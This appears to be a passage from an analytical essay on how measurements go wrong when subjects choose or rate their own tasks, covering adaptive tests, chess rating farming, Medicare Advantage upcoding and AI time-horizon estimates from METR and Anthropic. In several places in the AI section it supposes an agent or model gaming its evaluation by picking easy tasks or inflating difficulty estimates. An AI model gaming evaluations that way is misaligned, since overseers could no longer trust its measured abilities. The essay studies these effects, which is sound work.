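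Cui and colleagues' simulated candidates gained only 0.05 this way, even though the simulation let them spot every drop in difficulty of at least half a unit. Knowing that an answer is wrong rules out one option in five, which improves a blind guess from 20% to 25%. Real candidates did worse. Vispoel, Clough and colleagues (*Can Examinees Use Judgments of Item Difficulty to Improve Proficiency Estimates*, 2002) taught people two versions of the strategy and compared them with people who reviewed their answers as usual. The usual reviewers improved their ratings more, largely because the others misjudged which questions were harder. Vispoel, Clough and Bleiler (*A Closer Look at Using Judgments of Item Difficulty to Change Answers*, 2005) tested six versions in a follow-up, and even the best produced no average gain. However, these were vocabulary tests taken by people who had only just learned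 the strategy, and software that could estimate difficulty accurately might do better.

The Graduate Record Examination, an American test for entry to postgraduate study, once let candidates stop answering after a required minimum and wait for time to run out. A candidate could continue until she reached a question she expected to get wrong, then leave it unanswered. *Score Inflation due to Examinee Control of a Stopping Rule* (O'Neill, 1996) applied this strategy to real records from a 90-question adaptive test by cutting each one off just before the first wrong answer after the minimum. With a low minimum, ratings rose by about 0.1 logits on average. With a high minimum, they fell by about 0.1 because candidates gave up the chance of a later run of right answers.

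The gain is small because the candidate avoids only one wrong answer. Someone with ten right and nine wrong, instead of ten and ten, gains log(10/9), also about 0.1. The strategy added 0.2 logits or more about 1% of the time, and O'Neill thought a candidate just below a cut-off might take that gamble.

### Letting people set the difficulty

A self-adapted test lets candidates control difficulty openly, without the stealth of Wainer's strategy. They choose how hard the next question will be, and the computer supplies one at that level. *Self-Adapted Testing* (1987) reports an experiment that randomly assigned participants to a self-adapted test of verbal ability, a fairly hard fixed test or a fairly easy one, all using the same question bank. The self-adapted test gave higher Rasch estimates of ability, even though the model had already corrected for the difficulty people chose. Participants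 generally chose harder questions as the test went on.

*Differences Between Self-Adapted and Computerized Adaptive Tests* (Pitkin and Vispoel, 2001) combined the results of many such comparisons. Self-adapted tests gave ability estimates 0.12 standard deviations higher than adaptive tests did, and anxiety after the test was 0.19 standard deviations lower. Nervous people may perform closer to their true ability when they have some control. If so, the higher estimates are more accurate, at least for judging what people can do when calm.

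Part of the gain could also be a statistical artefact. If people choose a level at which they have an 80% chance of success and answer 20 questions, the log of the ratio of right to wrong answers will be about 0.1 logits too high on average. This is because a lucky run with one or two mistakes raises it more than an equally unlucky run lowers it. On questions with a 50% chance of success, the two effects cancel out. An evaluator can remove most of this bias with a correction like Wright's half answer. Letting people choose the level also makes scores less precise. *Psychometric Characteristics of Computer-Adaptive and Self-Adaptive Vocabulary Tests*, by Vispoel, found the adaptive version more reliable and quicker than the self-adaptive one.

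### When an evaluator can ignore how people got their questions

Jewsbury and colleagues consider how to estimate the properties of questions, including their difficulty, under two kinds of selection. Internal selection chooses questions using a person's earlier answers, as in an adaptive test, while external selection uses outside information such as education or location. With internal selection, the evaluator can ignore how the questions were assigned as long as the analysis includes all the answers the computer used to choose them, because those answers account for the whole connection between a person's ability and the questions they received.

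The difficulty model needs an adjustment under external selection, where the evaluator chooses who gets which tasks. If the evaluator gives hard questions to graduates and easy ones to school leavers but treats everyone as a single population, the hard questions look easier than they are because more able people answered them. The usual remedy is to give each group its own ability distribution.

Applying that remedy to an adaptive test exaggerates the differences between groups, because it counts the early answers twice, once as answers and once as the reason for putting someone in a group. Jewsbury and colleagues simulated 60,000 test-takers for each kind of selection. Using the right method for each kind gave no visible bias, while swapping the methods produced clear biases in opposite directions. Some real tests need both methods, such as PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills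 that chooses questions based partly on earlier answers and partly on education and whether someone is a native speaker.

Letting candidates change earlier answers can break the rule for internal selection, because the computer has chosen questions based on answers that are later replaced. Private advantage is a more serious problem. The remedy for external selection doesn't solve it, because that remedy assumes that people of equal ability do equally well on a question. Candidates who stop just before a likely mistake also use private knowledge, though they hide only one answer.

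### Choosing opponents in chess

Chess players can choose whom they play, and a rating system corrects for the strength of their opponents. The system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, predicts a player's average score from the difference D between the two ratings, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* gives a close approximation to the official table:

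expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The Elo formula for a player's expected score is the Rasch formula with the opponent's rating as the difficulty, and one logit equals about 174 rating points. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). The International Chess Federation's regulations (FIDE, 2023) set K at 10 for players who have reached a rating of 2400.

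Such a player gains 5 points for beating an equal and loses 5 for a defeat. Against someone 200 points weaker, the player's expected score is 0.76, so a win adds 2.4 points and a loss subtracts 7.6. If the expected scores are right, the player's rating won't change on average, whoever the opponents are.

But FIDE capped the rating difference at 400 points, where the table gives an expected score of 0.92. A top player therefore gained 0.8 points for beating anyone at least 400 points weaker. A player rated 2800 who met an opponent rated 1800 was scored as if the opponent were rated 2400, so the recorded difficulty was 600 points, or about 3.5 logits, too high.

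In September 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world rankings, won all 11 of his games in small American tournaments. *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025) reports that none of his opponents was rated above 2250. Each win added 0.8 points, for a total of 8.8, and his rating rose by nine. His aim was to reach the 40 games he needed to qualify by rating for the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which decides who challenges the world champion.

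FIDE removed the cap from 1 October 2025 for players rated 2650 or more, about 70 people, and said that this would make rating changes reflect performance more accurately. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) quotes FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, as saying "No more farming" and reports his statement that at least five other top players had regularly played strings of very weak opponents. Under the new rule, a player gains nothing for beating someone more than 735 points weaker and loses 5 points for a draw. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura soon won a Canadian tournament with 5.5 points out of 6 but lost 3.4 rating points.

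The new rule may have replaced one error with the opposite one. In *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*, TarjeiJS reports that the Polish grandmaster Bartlomiej Macieja objected that the Elo formula underestimates the weaker player's chances when the gap is very large. Suppose a top player scores 98% against opponents 800 points below. The player would gain an average of 0.6 points per game with the cap and lose 0.2 without it, because the table sets the expected score at 100%. FIDE could estimate the true figure from past games and adjust the table to match. Sutovsky acknowledged that FIDE had run no simulations before the change, and argued that they weren't necessary.

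David Howell, a British grandmaster, thought farming had never been a big problem and that the change would hurt players who make their living in open tournaments. He suggested leaving the cap alone and requiring a minimum average opponent rating to qualify for the Candidates. In rapid and blitz chess, which use shorter time limits, FIDE (2024) had already stopped rating games with a gap of 600 points or more if either player was above 2600. FIDE has since dropped rating as a way to qualify for the 2028 Candidates, which removes one of the main rewards for farming without changing the formula.

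## What happens when agents can make their tasks look harder?

A chess player can choose weak opponents but can't change those opponents' ratings. Hospitals and health insurers have more control over how difficult their work looks, because they supply the diagnoses that evaluators use to estimate how ill their patients were. Difficulty shaping in health care is usually called upcoding, although people disagree about whether the term covers true diagnoses that are recorded only because they bring in money.

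### How a diagnosis changes the score

Suppose a hospital operates on 1,000 heart patients and 20 of them die. The evaluator's formula puts each patient's risk of death at 2%, which makes 20 expected deaths and a ratio of observed to expected deaths of 1.0. The next year's patients are just as ill and 20 die again, but staff have gone through the notes more carefully and recorded kidney disease for 250 of them. The formula gives a patient with kidney disease a risk of 4%. Expected deaths rise to

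750 × 0.02 + 250 × 0.04 = 25

and the ratio falls to 20/25, or 0.8. The hospital's death rate now appears to be a fifth below average, with no patient better off. To reach 0.8 through better care, it would have had to save four lives.

The advantage lasts only while other hospitals record less. If they all start noting mild kidney disease, an evaluator who refits the formula will find that patients with the diagnosis die less often than before, and will give the diagnosis less weight. A hospital that still records only severe cases then gets too little credit for them.

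The largest sums are at stake in Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. In 2025, 55% of eligible people were in Medicare Advantage, the part that private insurers run. The government pays the insurer for each member and adjusts the payment by a risk score based on recorded diagnoses and personal details such as age and sex. The adjustment works the same way for these payments as it does for ratings, because an insurer gains when its members cost less than their recorded illnesses predict.

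MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a yearly report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with diabetes. In 2022 his insurer would have received $8,010, made up of $6,726 for his personal details and $1,284 for the diabetes. Also reporting vascular disease would have added $3,620. The 20 most common conditions in the formula are worth an average of about $3,400 each per year.

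### New York's heart surgeons

New York began collecting data on heart bypass operations in 1989 and soon published death rates adjusted for patients' risk factors, first by hospital and then by surgeon. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991, and the share with recorded heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients can hardly have become that much sicker in two years, and Green and Wintfeld attributed about two-fifths of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate to changes in how risk factors were recorded.

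That leaves more than half of the fall for other causes, such as better surgery. The new entries may also be accurate, since a busy surgical team had little reason to write down lung disease before anyone counted it.

### The cost in Medicare Advantage

Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, measured upcoding using the average risk score of everyone with Medicare in a county. Comparing the average scores of private and traditional Medicare could mislead, because the two may attract different people. But when people move from traditional Medicare to private plans, the county's population doesn't get any sicker or healthier, so its average score should stay the same. If the average rises as private plans grow, those plans must be recording the same people as sicker. For example, if the average rose by 0.6% when another tenth of the county's Medicare population joined private plans, that would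 mean joining adds 6% to a person's score.

They estimated that people's risk scores were 6% to 16% higher in private plans than they would have been in traditional Medicare, with more intense coding where insurers and doctors belonged to the same business. According to MedPAC's summary of the results, scores rose about 6% faster in the first year after joining and about 2% faster in the second. The method assumes that counties where private plans grew quickly weren't also becoming less healthy for some other reason.

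MedPAC's own estimate compares people of the same age and sex who also match on whether they qualify for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and whether they live in an institution. MedPAC projects that private plans' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. The government takes 5.9% off every score, which leaves the plans' scores about 4% higher. That difference would account for $22 billion of the $615 billion in total payments. MedPAC puts the extra payments from 2007 to 2026 at $233 billion.

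Supporters of the private plans give a lower figure. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo from the advocacy group Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, that puts the coding difference at 1.5–2%. But *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) explains that this is what remains after the 5.9% deduction, so it should be compared with MedPAC's 4%. Adler and colleagues also think the analysis probably overstates what the newest risk formula will achieve, because it applied the formula to data from 2022, before insurers could respond to it.

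MedPAC's method could also overstate coding inflation. MedPAC (2026) acknowledges that it attributes the whole difference between similar groups to coding, which would include any extra illness among private plan members. Curto, Politzer and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Intensity Variation in Medicare Advantage*, used death rates to account for differences in health and still found coding inflation of 8.4% in 2014, slightly more than MedPAC did. This suggests that sicker members are not the main explanation.

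Insurers find diagnoses in several ways. Some send doctors a form listing conditions a patient may have, and pay for each completed form or each confirmed diagnosis. They also arrange health assessments, sometimes at the member's home, and have staff search medical records for conditions the doctor didn't report. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* finds that these chart reviews add otherwise unreported diagnoses, and so raise payments, for one member in six. MedPAC found that insurers received about $34 billion in 2023 for diagnoses that appeared only in an assessment or a chart review, with no other sign that a doctor or hospital had dealt with the condition that year. These diagnoses accounted for about half of the coding difference.

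Some insurers gain far more than others. AJMC (2025) reports an estimate that UnitedHealth Group received 42% of the $33 billion that coding differences added to payments in 2021.

An insurer can use the extra money to attract members. Medicare sets a benchmark price for each county and multiplies it by the insurer's average risk score. If the insurer bids less than that, it gets most of the difference to spend on extra benefits. MedPAC illustrates the effect with three imaginary plans that cover identical people, each costing $900 a month. Plan A has 3.5 out of five stars for quality and can offer $15 of extra benefits a month. Plan B has the same quality rating but records more diagnoses, which raises its average risk score from 0.97 to 1.03 and lets it offer $52. Plan Z records no more diagnoses than Plan A but has five stars, which earns it a bonus from Medicare and lets it offer $49.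 In this example, recording more diagnoses pays for slightly more extra benefits than earning the top quality rating.

### Fuller records or false ones?

Intensive coding has a reasonable defence. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors for procedures, so they have little reason to list every diagnosis, and some real illnesses go unrecorded. MedPAC accepts that this explains part of the difference. An insurer that notices signs of untreated diabetes in old test results may also be helping the member.

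However, even perfectly accurate records can lead to overpayment, because CMS works out the value of each diagnosis from traditional Medicare's incomplete ones. Suppose that 20 people in every 100 have a certain disease. People with the disease cost $10,000 a year and everyone else costs $5,000, but doctors in traditional Medicare record only half the cases. The 90 people without a recorded diagnosis cost $5,556 on average, because ten of them have the disease. The formula therefore pays $5,556 for everyone and adds $4,444 for the diagnosis. If a private insurer has 100 such people and records all 20 cases, it receives

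100 × $5,556 + 20 × $4,444 ≈ $644,000

for care that costs $600,000. The insurer hasn't lied about anyone, but Medicare pays it 7% too much, because the basic rate already includes the cost of the cases that traditional Medicare misses.

So the extra diagnoses can cost taxpayers money even if they are accurate. Their accuracy still matters when deciding how to respond, because nobody should prosecute an insurer for keeping good records.

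Test results can show whether private plans have sicker members. Oseran and colleagues (2025), cited by MedPAC, used laboratory data and medical records and found that obesity, high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare, though diabetes was. But in the data that insurers submitted for payment, Kronick and colleagues (2025) found obesity recorded 96% more often than in traditional Medicare, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Sicker members can't explain differences that large, but more complete recording still might, since doctors can easily leave out a diagnosis of obesity.

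Treatment is a better test of that explanation, because patients with a serious disease usually get some care for it. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (2026) compares people who switch from traditional Medicare to different insurers' contracts in the same area, and ranks the contracts by how often these people receive various diagnoses. Members of the contracts with the highest relative diagnosis rates were less likely to get the procedures and prescriptions relevant to their diagnoses.

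In a working paper that MedPAC describes, Meyers and colleagues (2025) followed patients whose family doctors joined company-owned practices. The patients' risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. But the patients used no more care, and risk scores calculated from their prescriptions didn't rise.

These findings don't prove that the diagnoses were false, because a mild condition may need no treatment, and an insurer that codes heavily may also limit care. But if insurers were mainly discovering serious illness that traditional Medicare had missed, we would expect more treatment.

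### Choosing patients within a score

Accurate diagnoses would not prevent task selection, because people with the same diagnoses can differ greatly in cost. Medicare introduced diagnosis-based risk scores in 2004 because insurers had been attracting unusually healthy people and getting paid too much for them. In *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, Brown, Duggan and colleagues found that insurers then enrolled people with higher risk scores, as intended. But these people cost significantly less than their scores predicted, and overpayments rose. An earlier draft by Brown and colleagues shows that insurers selected less on the characteristics in the risk-score formula and more on those it left out.

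This could happen because costs vary more among people with high scores. Suppose an insurer receives $4,000 for a healthy person, who may cost $2,000 to $6,000, and $20,000 for a person with heart failure, who may cost $5,000 to $50,000. It can gain at most $2,000 by attracting a healthy person, but up to $15,000 by attracting someone with mild heart failure. A correction that is accurate on average can thus make it more profitable to select patients.

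Insurers can benefit from this without interviewing applicants. A plan that limits the choice of doctors or requires approval before treatment may put off people who expect to need a lot of care. Some people also see doctors less often for reasons unrelated to their health.

To estimate the effect of selection, MedPAC compares what people cost in traditional Medicare before they switched to a private plan with what their risk scores predicted, then projects how that gap changes over time. It estimates that in 2023 private plan members would have cost traditional Medicare 9% less than their scores predicted. For 2026, it attributes $57 billion of extra payments to selection, over twice as much as to coding. Without either effect, private plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. After subtracting that $3 billion, the total extra spending is $76 billion.

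The selection figure is less certain than it looks, because many private-plan members have never been in traditional Medicare. *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (2026) gives a different estimate and notes that the result depends heavily on how closely these people resemble those who switched from traditional Medicare. MedPAC replies that two recent studies found even stronger selection among people who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible for Medicare.

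Selection and coding also compound. Suppose a woman's diagnoses predict costs of $10,000, but her care costs $9,100. Her new insurer then records enough extra conditions to raise the prediction by 10%, to $11,000. Before any deduction, Medicare pays 21% more than her care costs, whereas selection or coding alone would have added about 10%.

Surgeons can avoid patients more directly than insurers can. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national data on all Medicare patients at risk of heart surgery to study what happened after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for bypass surgery. The data included patients who never had an operation, since figures for bypass patients alone would have missed anyone the surgeons turned away.

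Hospitals did fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and instead gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Patients did end up at hospitals better suited to them, which is one aim of report cards. But Dranove and colleagues found that, overall, spending rose and patients' health suffered, especially among the sickest, and they concluded that the report cards did harm, at least in the short run.

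The published rates already allowed for risk, but a surgeon, like the job centres' caseworkers, can see things the formula leaves out, such as frailty. She may also worry about bad luck. If she does 100 operations a year with two expected deaths, a third death raises her ratio of actual to expected deaths from 1.0 to 1.5.

### What Medicare has tried

The simplest remedy is the across-the-board deduction. Medicare started with 3.41% in 2010, and since 2018 the deduction has been about 5.9%, the minimum the law allows. CMS could set a higher figure but never has, and *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027* (Becker's) reports that CMS will keep the minimum for another year. In 2026, the deduction cancels a little under two-thirds of the average coding difference, and it would have to be 9.3% to cancel all of it.

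An average correction is unfair to insurers that code lightly. In 2024, about half of all insurers, with 16% of members, lost more from the deduction than they gained from coding, while eight insurers had risk scores more than 20% above traditional Medicare's before the deduction. The deduction also does little to discourage upcoding, because a diagnosis worth $3,400 still brings in about $3,200 afterwards. A cautious insurer may even decide it has to code more to keep up with the others. MedPAC suggests that CMS could group insurers by how intensively they code and deduct more from the heaviest coders.

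CMS has had more success by changing which diagnoses count. Its latest formula, V28, dropped about 2,000 diagnosis codes and took full effect in 2026 after a two-year transition. CMS removed angina, a type of chest pain, because private plans reported it much more often than traditional Medicare. Among the fifth of contracts that coded most heavily, angina was 2.5 times as common. V28 also pays the same for diabetes with and without complications, so insurers gain nothing by exaggerating its severity.

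MedPAC found that in 2024 the coding difference was about 9% under V28, compared with 18% under the old formula. Scores fell most for the insurers that coded most heavily and hardly changed for those that recorded less than traditional Medicare. The effect varied widely even among insurers with similar coding differences under the old formula. Three that had differences of 14.5% to 14.9% under that formula had differences of 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under V28.

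Part of this gain may not last. When CMS dropped some diagnoses in an earlier revision, coding grew unusually fast from 2014 to 2015 as insurers adjusted. CMS (2026) expects underlying coding trends to raise risk scores by another 2.45% in 2027.

Dropping diagnoses also gives insurers new opportunities to select patients. Insurers are now paid no more for diabetes with severe complications than for a mild case, so they have a reason to prefer patients with mild cases. Brown and colleagues' results suggest that insurers will respond to such incentives. CMS could instead reduce the weight of doubtful diagnoses, which would weaken but not remove the incentives to exaggerate diagnoses and to select patients.

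MedPAC's estimates don't yet show whether insurers have changed whom they enrol. From 2023 to 2026, extra payments due to coding fell from $38 billion to $22 billion, while those due to selection rose from $40 billion to $57 billion. But the 2026 figures are projections, and most of the increase in selection payments comes from growth in the programme. Selection payments rose only from 10% to 11% of what the same people would have cost in traditional Medicare.

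CMS can also reject diagnoses from certain sources. From 2027, it will ignore diagnoses from chart reviews that the insurer hasn't linked to a particular visit, except for people who have just changed insurers. Fiedler (2026) notes that such reviews raised average risk scores by about 1.8% in 2021. He suspects CMS assumes that insurers will recover only a small fraction of the lost diagnoses.

MedPAC would go further and exclude diagnoses that appear only in health assessments. It also wants CMS to use two years of records instead of one. Two years of records would be more complete, because a chronic disease that a traditional Medicare doctor forgets to note in one year may appear in the other.

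Audits check whether a patient's medical record supports the diagnoses that the insurer reported. When CMS audited 37 contracts for 2007, it found that it had overpaid most of them by well over 10%. It recovered only $13.7 million, because it reclaimed money only for the 7,437 people whose records it had checked. It did no audits for the next three years. Preliminary results of 90 audits from 2011 to 2013 showed net overpayments in 71.

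In 2023 CMS issued a rule that would let it apply the error rate in a sample to many more of the insurer's members, starting with payments for 2018. Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued, and a court struck down the rule in September 2025. CMS has appealed. It has also promised to audit every contract and has selected 355 for audits of 2019 payments, but it is still unclear how much money it can recover. The simulations in *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* suggest that CMS could recover overpayments faster by starting with the heaviest coders, even with an imperfect ranking, if a diagnosis is fairly uncommon and its frequency varies widely between contracts.

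Humana's case concerned an allowance that CMS announced in 2012 and later dropped, for errors in traditional Medicare's own records. Insurers have a reasonable argument for it. If some people in traditional Medicare have a diagnosis on file but not the disease, they lower the average cost of patients with that diagnosis, and the formula then assigns the diagnosis a lower value. An insurer that has to prove every case is therefore paid too little for the real ones.

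Audits also can't correct overpayments that result from accurate coding. An auditor who checked all 100 people in the earlier example would find a correct diagnosis for each of the 20 with the disease, and Medicare would still be paying their insurer 7% too much.

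## Where do measurements of AI ability depend on chosen or self-rated tasks?

Researchers who measure AI ability often have no equivalent of the medical record that an auditor can request to check an insurer's diagnosis. Depending on the study, users choose the AI system's tasks, the system estimates how long those tasks would take a human, or it judges whether it succeeded. The results can be badly wrong even though usually nobody is trying to game them.

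### METR's fixed set of tasks

METR tests every AI agent on the same set of tasks, so agents can't choose their own. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR runs each one six times. Most of the recorded task lengths come from timing professionals, but where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. Software scores the results, and people review any runs that look like reward hacking.

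The time horizon is the task length at which an agent's fitted success curve crosses 50%. If the curve passes through 80% at one hour and 20% at four hours, the horizon is two hours, the midpoint on a log scale.

In March 2025, the best public models had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its older tasks. This is probably because an agent that solves nearly every task gives little evidence of its limits.

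Harder tasks help with that, but it is hard to get people to spend days or weeks on a test, so the task lengths may have to be estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated" to take humans far longer than the original ones.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than the horizons themselves. If every recorded time is twice what it should be, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with various assumptions about the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's averages also leave out people who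 never finished, and taking those failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend could still be wrong if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

The time a task takes humans is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. An agent that could choose its tasks would therefore skip the 2-minute ones, because it would do about as well on the 30-minute ones and get a time horizon up to 15 times as long.

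Agents can't game METR's scores this way, because METR chooses the tasks and keeps some of them private. A company can still train its models on similar tasks. Software can also score only some kinds of tasks, and METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole.

### Two hours or nineteen

In the January 2026 report of its Economic Index, a series on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared METR's figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with data from ordinary use. The researchers sampled a million conversations from Claude.ai, the consumer chat service, and a million records from the API, a programming interface used mostly by businesses. They grouped these by the tasks in O*NET, a catalogue of what people do in different occupations, and fitted a straight line to the success rates.

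| | METR's tasks | API | Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tasks | METR | Mostly businesses | Consumers |
| Source of human times | Mostly timed professionals | Claude's estimates | Claude's estimates |
| Who judges success | Software, with human checks | Claude | Claude |
| Can users split up the task and correct mistakes? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length at which Claude succeeds half the time | 2 hours | About 3.5 hours | About 19 hours |

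Anthropic gives two reasons for the gap. Users bring tasks they are fairly confident Claude can do, and they break complex tasks into smaller steps, which lets Claude correct its course.

Either reason could have a large effect. Suppose people have 100 jobs that would each take a human 19 hours, and Claude could do 10 of them unaided. If users are good at spotting those 10, they might bring Claude 8 of them and only 8 of the other 90. Claude would then succeed at 8 of 16, or half. But users who pick 16 jobs at random could get the same result by helping. Claude would finish one or two alone, and six or seven more with users splitting up the work and pointing out mistakes.

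Users' corrections could plausibly help that much. If a job has ten steps and Claude has a 93% chance of getting each one right, it completes the job about half the time. If the user catches half the mistakes and Claude then fixes them, the success rate rises to about 70%.

Anthropic's data contain only the 8 successes out of 16, with no record of the jobs people did themselves or never thought to give to Claude. So they can't show how much of the gap comes from choice and how much from help. The difference between 3.5 hours for the API and 19 hours for chat doesn't settle it either. Help may explain some of that difference, since chat users can easily go back and forth with Claude, but the customers are different too, and Anthropic says API tasks are typically more challenging.

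Anthropic could learn more by taking a random sample of users' jobs and giving each one to Claude in a single request, with no help afterwards. The fall in the success rate would show how much help matters for the jobs people bring. To measure the effect of people choosing which jobs to bring, Anthropic would also need a sample of the jobs they don't bring. Even then, the two effects may not simply add together, since people who are good at splitting up jobs probably choose ones that are easy to split.

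The gap may also have causes that Anthropic doesn't mention. Claude estimated that the average task in an earlier sample of Claude.ai conversations would have taken a person about an hour and a half. Few kinds of task can therefore average near 19 hours, so that figure probably depends on extending the fitted line well beyond most of the data.

Success rates also seem to fall slowly as tasks get harder. Claude judged that it succeeded at 66% of tasks requiring a college degree and 70% of those requiring less than a high school education. When success falls this slowly, a small error in judging it greatly changes the estimated task length at which Claude succeeds half the time. If success fell by five percentage points each time the length doubled, a judge who was 16 points too generous could raise that estimate from 2 hours to 19, even without any choice of tasks or help with them.

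None of this is evidence of gaming. Users want to get their work done and gain nothing by lengthening Claude's time horizon, and Anthropic itself pointed out the selection bias. The 19-hour figure may be useful to someone who wants to know how Claude does on the jobs people give it, with the help they provide, but it would be misleading to advertise it as the length of job Claude can do alone.

### Lower figures from inside the companies

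Agents don't always have longer time horizons on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If both kinds of task had the same recorded difficulty, an agent could raise its difficulty-adjusted score by 2.4 logits by switching from the coding tasks to the checks.

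Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares in-house data from OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's tasks. The METR-based estimates of the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time are 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes this gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored tests tend to leave out.

That is plausible, but the ratios look more exact than they are. The METR-based estimates are projections from a general index of AI capability, and, as Naam discusses, some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Impossible tasks matter a lot at the 80% level. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall.

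### Estimates made by the model

The Economic Index uses Claude to estimate how long a person would need for each task. Anthropic had tested such estimates on 1,000 software jobs with known completion times, taken from Jira, a program teams use to track work. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.44 between Claude's estimates and the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the estimates ranked all the jobs correctly from shortest to longest.

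Claude came this close to the developers even though it saw only each job's title and description, while they knew the code. But correcting for difficulty takes more than putting tasks in the right order. When Anthropic compared the logs of the estimated and actual times, the correlation was 0.46 for Claude and 0.67 for the developers. Squaring these correlations shows that Claude's estimates account for about 21% of the variation in the log of the actual time, and the developers' for about 45%. Giving Claude ten worked examples raised its correlation only to 0.48 and made its ranking slightly worse.

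Claude's estimates were more consistent than accurate. When Anthropic asked for estimates on 1,800 conversations using different wordings of the question, the answers correlated at 0.89 or more. That correlation doesn't show the estimates were accurate, because a model can easily repeat the same error across wordings.

Claude also overestimated short jobs and underestimated long ones, which compresses the difficulty scale. Suppose it estimates 2-hour tasks correctly but records 8-hour tasks as 4 hours and 30-minute tasks as 1 hour. An agent that succeeds at half of its 30-minute tasks then gets a time horizon of 1 hour, and one that succeeds at half of its 8-hour tasks gets 4 hours. The second agent's true horizon is 16 times as long as the first's, but the scores show it as only four times as long. Because these errors raise scores on short tasks and lower them on long ones, anyone paid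 by such a score has a reason to stick to short tasks.

Claude may have compressed the scale because it had so little information. The best guess about a job with a vague title is close to the average for all jobs, so an estimate can be biased without being strategic. The bias could become strategic if the model gained from high estimates, as can happen when AI systems are trained to invent hard tasks for one another.

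An evaluator also can't fix the 19-hour figure just by stretching the scale. A cautious guesser will underestimate most jobs that really take 19 hours, but the jobs it estimates at 19 hours can still take that long on average, because some of them are shorter jobs that it overestimated.

### Developers who held tasks back

METR had a problem with chosen tasks in its own productivity research. In an early 2025 study, it found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. It began a second study that August with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

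METR (2026) announced in February that the new results were unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of developers said in a survey that they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to take part at all, and METR thinks cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour made both problems worse.

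Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change how much time AI appears to save. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight would each take 5 hours without AI and 4.75 hours with it, and the other two would each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If she submits only the eight, AI appears to save 5% of her time, but it would save about 48% over all ten. Randomly choosing which submitted tasks she does with AI can't correct this, because she has already left out the other two.

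The raw results showed a time saving of 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. This undermines even the comparison between submitted tasks, because the tasks people finish without AI may be the easier ones. METR considered this a smaller problem than developers withholding tasks.

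The withholding is well documented in the developers' own reports, but it doesn't look like gaming. METR paid developers by the hour whatever the result, so they had nothing to gain by making AI look less useful. They just didn't want to spend 20 hours on a job that would take two with AI. A company that wanted to show that its AI tools save time could use the same freedom to push the result the other way, by submitting only jobs that AI does well.

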